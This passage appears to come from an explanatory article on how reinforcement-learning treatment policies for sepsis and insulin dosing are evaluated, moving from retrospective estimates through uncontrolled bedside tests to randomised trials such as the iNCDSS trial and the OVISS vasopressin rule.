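No kind of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice. The single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077), and it led to significantly better decisions than advice on which options to avoid.

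Doctors who saw a single AI recommendation used it but chose much better treatments than the AI did. They chose exactly what the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they hadn't seen its advice. If they had followed the advice in some cases and ignored it in the rest, regardless of its quality, they would have chosen a top-rated treatment about 44% of the time. Instead, they often adjusted poor advice, for example by accepting the fluid dose and changing the vasopressor. A few said the advice made them think harder about the patient.

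These percentages come from six difficult cases shown on a screen, and the ratings are expert opinion, not patient outcomes. Still, the gap between 31.8% and 56.3% is large enough to show that the quality of an AI's recommendations can be a poor predictor of the quality of doctors' decisions.

### Testing in stages

Zhao arranges the evidence for a policy as a ladder with six rungs:

1. **Formulation:** the choices, timing and reward make clinical sense.
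2. **Identification:** the records can support the comparison.
3. **Estimation:** the policy has a higher estimated value than usual care and simple baselines.
4. **Stress testing:** the result holds under other plausible assumptions and in subgroups.
5. **Prospective study:** the policy helps when staff use it.
6. **Lifecycle:** the benefit lasts as patients, staff and practice change.

Retrospective research can reach the fourth rung. Zhao describes the field as "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence" and proposes that every study state the highest rung it reached.

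The first stage of the fifth rung is silent running, in which the program receives live data but the doctors on duty don't see its advice. This can expose broken data feeds, late results and dangerous recommendations, but it can't show a benefit because nobody's treatment changes. In supervised use, doctors see the advice and decide what to do with it. Researchers learn how often doctors accept it, but without a comparison group they can't tell whether it helped. A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to care with or without the AI, so hidden confounders balance out on average. For frequent, low-risk decisions such as whether to send a reminder, researchers can run a micro-randomised trial, which randomises each decision instead of each patient.

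In 2018, the AI Clinician's developers reported that its policy had a higher estimated value than clinicians' treatment, but no results from a randomised trial of the system have been published. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run the system silently in two NHS trusts and then show clinicians its advice. The registry entry, *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations*, lists an expected enrolment of 15. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the next step, which was to run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units, with 64 participants, to prepare for a large randomised trial.

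XP2 was due to finish in June 2023. Its registry record still lists it as not yet enrolling, and a copy retrieved in June 2026 gives its status as unknown, with no update since February 2023. Neither study appears to have any published patient outcomes. Even complete results would show little about survival, because XP1's silent stage did not change treatment and XP2 was far too small to detect a realistic difference in deaths.

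### Insulin dosing with and without a control group

Insulin dosing is easier to test than sepsis treatment because doctors measure glucose several times a day and can see the effect of a dose within hours. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a system called RL-DITR on the hospital records of 12,981 people with type 2 diabetes, then moved in several steps to testing it on patients. One part simulates a patient's glucose, and the other learns doses by trying them in the simulator and by imitating doctors.

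The researchers first tested RL-DITR on 40 past patients. Its doses differed from those of an expert panel by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. In a second hospital, experts who didn't know which plan came from the AI preferred it to the treating doctor's about 65% of the time. Endocrinologists then assessed its advice at the bedside for 20 patients.

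In the final step, doctors used RL-DITR to treat 16 patients for five days and accepted 90.2% of its recommendations. Mean glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24, and no patient had a severe episode of low glucose.

The trial had no control group, so it can't show how much of this fall the AI caused. The patients were in hospital to bring their glucose under control, and specialists would have adjusted their insulin anyway. Hospital meals and other diabetes drugs may also have helped. Some patients probably had unusually high readings on the first day, which would have come down on their own. Doctors also overruled about one recommendation in ten, so the result reflects the joint policy of the AI and the doctors.

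Doctors used a different system, iNCDSS, to treat 23 patients for a week in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which also had no control group. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) added one, randomising 149 patients at three Shanghai hospitals to five days of insulin doses from either iNCDSS or senior doctors.

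| Test | Comparison | Difference in glucose |
|---|---|---|
| RL-DITR, 16 patients | Last 24 hours minus first 24 hours | −2.5 mmol/L |
| iNCDSS, 23 patients | Last 24 hours minus first 24 hours | −3.4 mmol/L |
| iNCDSS, 149 patients | AI group minus senior doctors' group | −0.25 mmol/L (95% interval −0.75 to 0.24) |

The first two rows use finger-prick readings and the third uses a continuous sensor. In the randomised trial, finger-prick readings before meals and at bedtime were 0.3 to 0.8 mmol/L lower in the AI group, a much smaller difference than 3.4 mmol/L. Senior doctors would probably have achieved most of the improvement seen in the uncontrolled test.

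The trial's main outcome was the share of time patients' glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L). It averaged 76.4% in the AI group and 73.6% in the doctors' group, an estimated difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0). Ying and colleagues had decided in advance that the AI would count as non-inferior if the interval excluded a deficit of 6 points, or about 86 minutes a day. The AI met this criterion because the interval's lower limit was −2.7 points, a deficit of about 39 minutes a day.

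The interval also includes zero, so the trial didn't show that the AI was better. If the true difference is 2.7 points, a trial would need about 1,200 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This trial was too short to measure complications of diabetes, and it excluded patients with severe infections or severe kidney disease.

Doctors adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations (98.9%), so the joint policy was almost the same as the AI's policy. Their review may still have prevented harm, because the eight recommendations they didn't adopt could have been the most dangerous ones. Endocrinologists also chose each patient's type of insulin treatment, leaving the AI to set the doses.

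The doctors in the control group were a demanding comparison because each had more than ten years' experience in endocrinology, whereas many hospital patients have their insulin adjusted by less experienced staff. The AI might have a larger advantage over such staff, but they might also miss more of its mistakes, so researchers would need to test it on wards with less experienced staff.

The result is consistent with the system's earlier performance on records. Chen and colleagues trained it to predict insulin doses using the records of 3,275 patients. On test data, its typical (root-mean-square) error was 1.30 units, and according to Ying and colleagues it matched senior doctors. A system that doses like senior doctors should control glucose about as well as they do, and in the trial it did. But a dosing error can't be converted into a forecast of how long patients will spend in the target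 range, so the trial had no numerical forecast to test.

### A sepsis rule that still needs a trial

Doctors treating septic shock usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to learn a rule for deciding each hour whether to start vasopressin. They then tested the rule on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

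| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point | 0.37 µg/kg/min | 0.20 µg/kg/min |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The odds of death were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule than when they didn't (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the test patients died in hospital. An effect of this size would lower 41% mortality to about 36%.

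Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 14% started it in the recommended hour. More than half of all patients never received the drug but would have under the rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues therefore had to estimate the effect of a large change in practice from limited overlap between the rule and what doctors did.

Weak confounding could explain the result. The E-value, which is how strong a hidden confounder would need to be to explain away the result, is 1.46 for the main estimate and only 1.27 for the upper confidence limit of 0.91. The records did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. Either could plausibly be a confounder of that strength.

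The kidney results are another reason for doubt. The odds of needing dialysis or similar treatment were 53% lower when care matched the rule. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a May 2025 critique, earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths and little improvement in kidney problems. Those trials didn't test this rule, but such a large difference in kidney treatment suggests that patients whose care matched the rule were healthier to begin with.

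Kalimouttou and colleagues also checked a control outcome, whether death occurred in an odd- or even-numbered time block. They found no significant association, but the odds ratio was 1.17 with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44, so the check could have missed a bias as large as the reported benefit. The main result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers divided the records into two-hour blocks or changed the reward weights.

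The Bottom Line criticises those weights as arbitrary. Death subtracts 20 points and each hour of survival adds 1, so counting only these two terms, a patient who dies after 44 hours scores the same as one who moves to an ordinary ward after 24. The critique also objects that the learning algorithm could choose treatments that similar patients had never received, without any penalty. It still favours a bedside test in which a doctor checks the decisions. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah cautions that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

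No trial of the learned rule appears to have been published, although HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to use it in hospitals. A trial would need about 3,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 41% to 36%.

Two randomised trials address the simpler question of whether earlier vasopressin helps. Intermountain Health Care's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* compares higher and lower thresholds for starting the drug in 2,050 patients. Cleveland Clinic's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* is a pilot, planned for 300 patients, in which the records system prompts doctors to start the drug. According to another registry entry for the pilot, *Early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock*, norepinephrine doses of 10 to 20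 µg per minute trigger the prompts in one group and doses of 20 to 35 µg per minute trigger them in the other.

For a patient weighing 75 kg, the OVISS rule's median starting point is 15 µg per minute and the doctors' is 28. The pilot therefore compares timings close to the rule's and the doctors'. If earlier treatment helps, that will support the rule's general advice to treat earlier, but it won't show that the rule picks the right patients or that 87% of patients need the drug.

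### Other trials and the missing costs

Insulin management has probably had more randomised trials than most other areas, but still only a few. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the seven trials found in a search up to July 2026, including the iNCDSS trial. The systems range from dose calculators to automatic insulin delivery, and the reviewers judged them too different to combine in one estimate. None of the trials found an increase in severe low glucose, but most were small and short.

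Some of these trials also provide little evidence about learning from patient records. In one pilot, six adults with type 1 diabetes spent a week using an automatic insulin system run by a small neural network and another week using their usual devices. Their glucose stayed in the target range for more of the time with the automatic system, but the network closely reproduced the doses of an existing control program, so the pilot didn't test a policy learned from clinicians' decisions.

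In at least one insulin trial, cited by Ying and colleagues, professionals who used an AI program called d-Nav achieved better glucose control than professionals without it. The program adjusts insulin doses every one to four weeks. However, neither the iNCDSS trial nor the sepsis advice experiment showed a significant improvement on its main measure over doctors working without AI.

The insulin studies don't establish whether the systems are cost-effective. The published results for RL-DITR and iNCDSS don't include costs, and Rodrigues and colleagues did not list cost among the outcomes they set out to collect. If iNCDSS controls glucose about as well as a senior doctor, the case for buying it depends largely on whether it saves time or money. Ten doctors gave it an average of 4.2 out of 5 for saving time, but that rating can't be converted into minutes.

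If the system saved a specialist 5 minutes per patient per day over a five-day stay, the time saved would be worth $50 per patient at $120 an hour. A licence fee of $60 per patient would exceed that saving, while a fee of $20 would leave the hospital $30 better off. A trial that recorded staff time, length of stay and the cost of running the system could show whether it saves money.

### Do retrospective results predict trial results?

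To answer this, researchers need policies that have both a retrospective estimate and a trial result. The two should use the same outcome, a similar comparator and similar patients. None of the systems described here meets all of these conditions.

| System | Retrospective result | Test with patients or doctors | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician | Higher estimated value than clinicians | Silent running and bedside feasibility studies | Published patient outcomes |
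| RL-DITR | Doses closer to experts' than junior doctors' were | Glucose fell in 16 patients | A control group |
| iNCDSS | Doses about as accurate as senior doctors' | Non-inferior glucose control in 149 patients | A retrospective estimate of glucose control |
| OVISS | Odds ratio for death of 0.81 | None published | A trial of the rule |
| Sepsis advice AI | Higher value overall, lower in some complex cases | Written cases with 228 doctors | Patient outcomes |

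The iNCDSS and sepsis advice studies come closest to testing whether retrospective evidence predicts later results, and in both it pointed in roughly the right direction. For iNCDSS, dosing like senior doctors led to similar glucose control. The sepsis AI was weaker on complex patient records and again on complex written cases. Neither comparison tests whether off-policy evaluation can predict how much patients benefit.

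A few complete pairs wouldn't settle the question either. If five pairs had a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.99. With 32 pairs, the number of drug trials the RCT-DUPLICATE project emulated, it would run from about 0.63 to 0.90.

Researchers have little reason to run a trial of a policy that scored badly on patient records, so most policies with both a score from records and a trial result would be high-scoring ones. Their trial results could show whether high-scoring policies benefit patients, but not whether low scores correctly identify bad policies.

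Randomised trials could supply better pairs of forecasts and results if researchers planned for them. Before looking at the AI group's results, analysts could apply off-policy evaluation to the control group's records to forecast how patients would do under the AI. The forecast and the trial result would then cover the same hospitals, period, outcome and type of patient. The forecast would also need to account for doctors changing some recommendations, using acceptance rates from an earlier supervised test. The 74 control patients in the iNCDSS trial would be too few for a precise enough forecast, but a trial with thousands of patients could provide a useful test.
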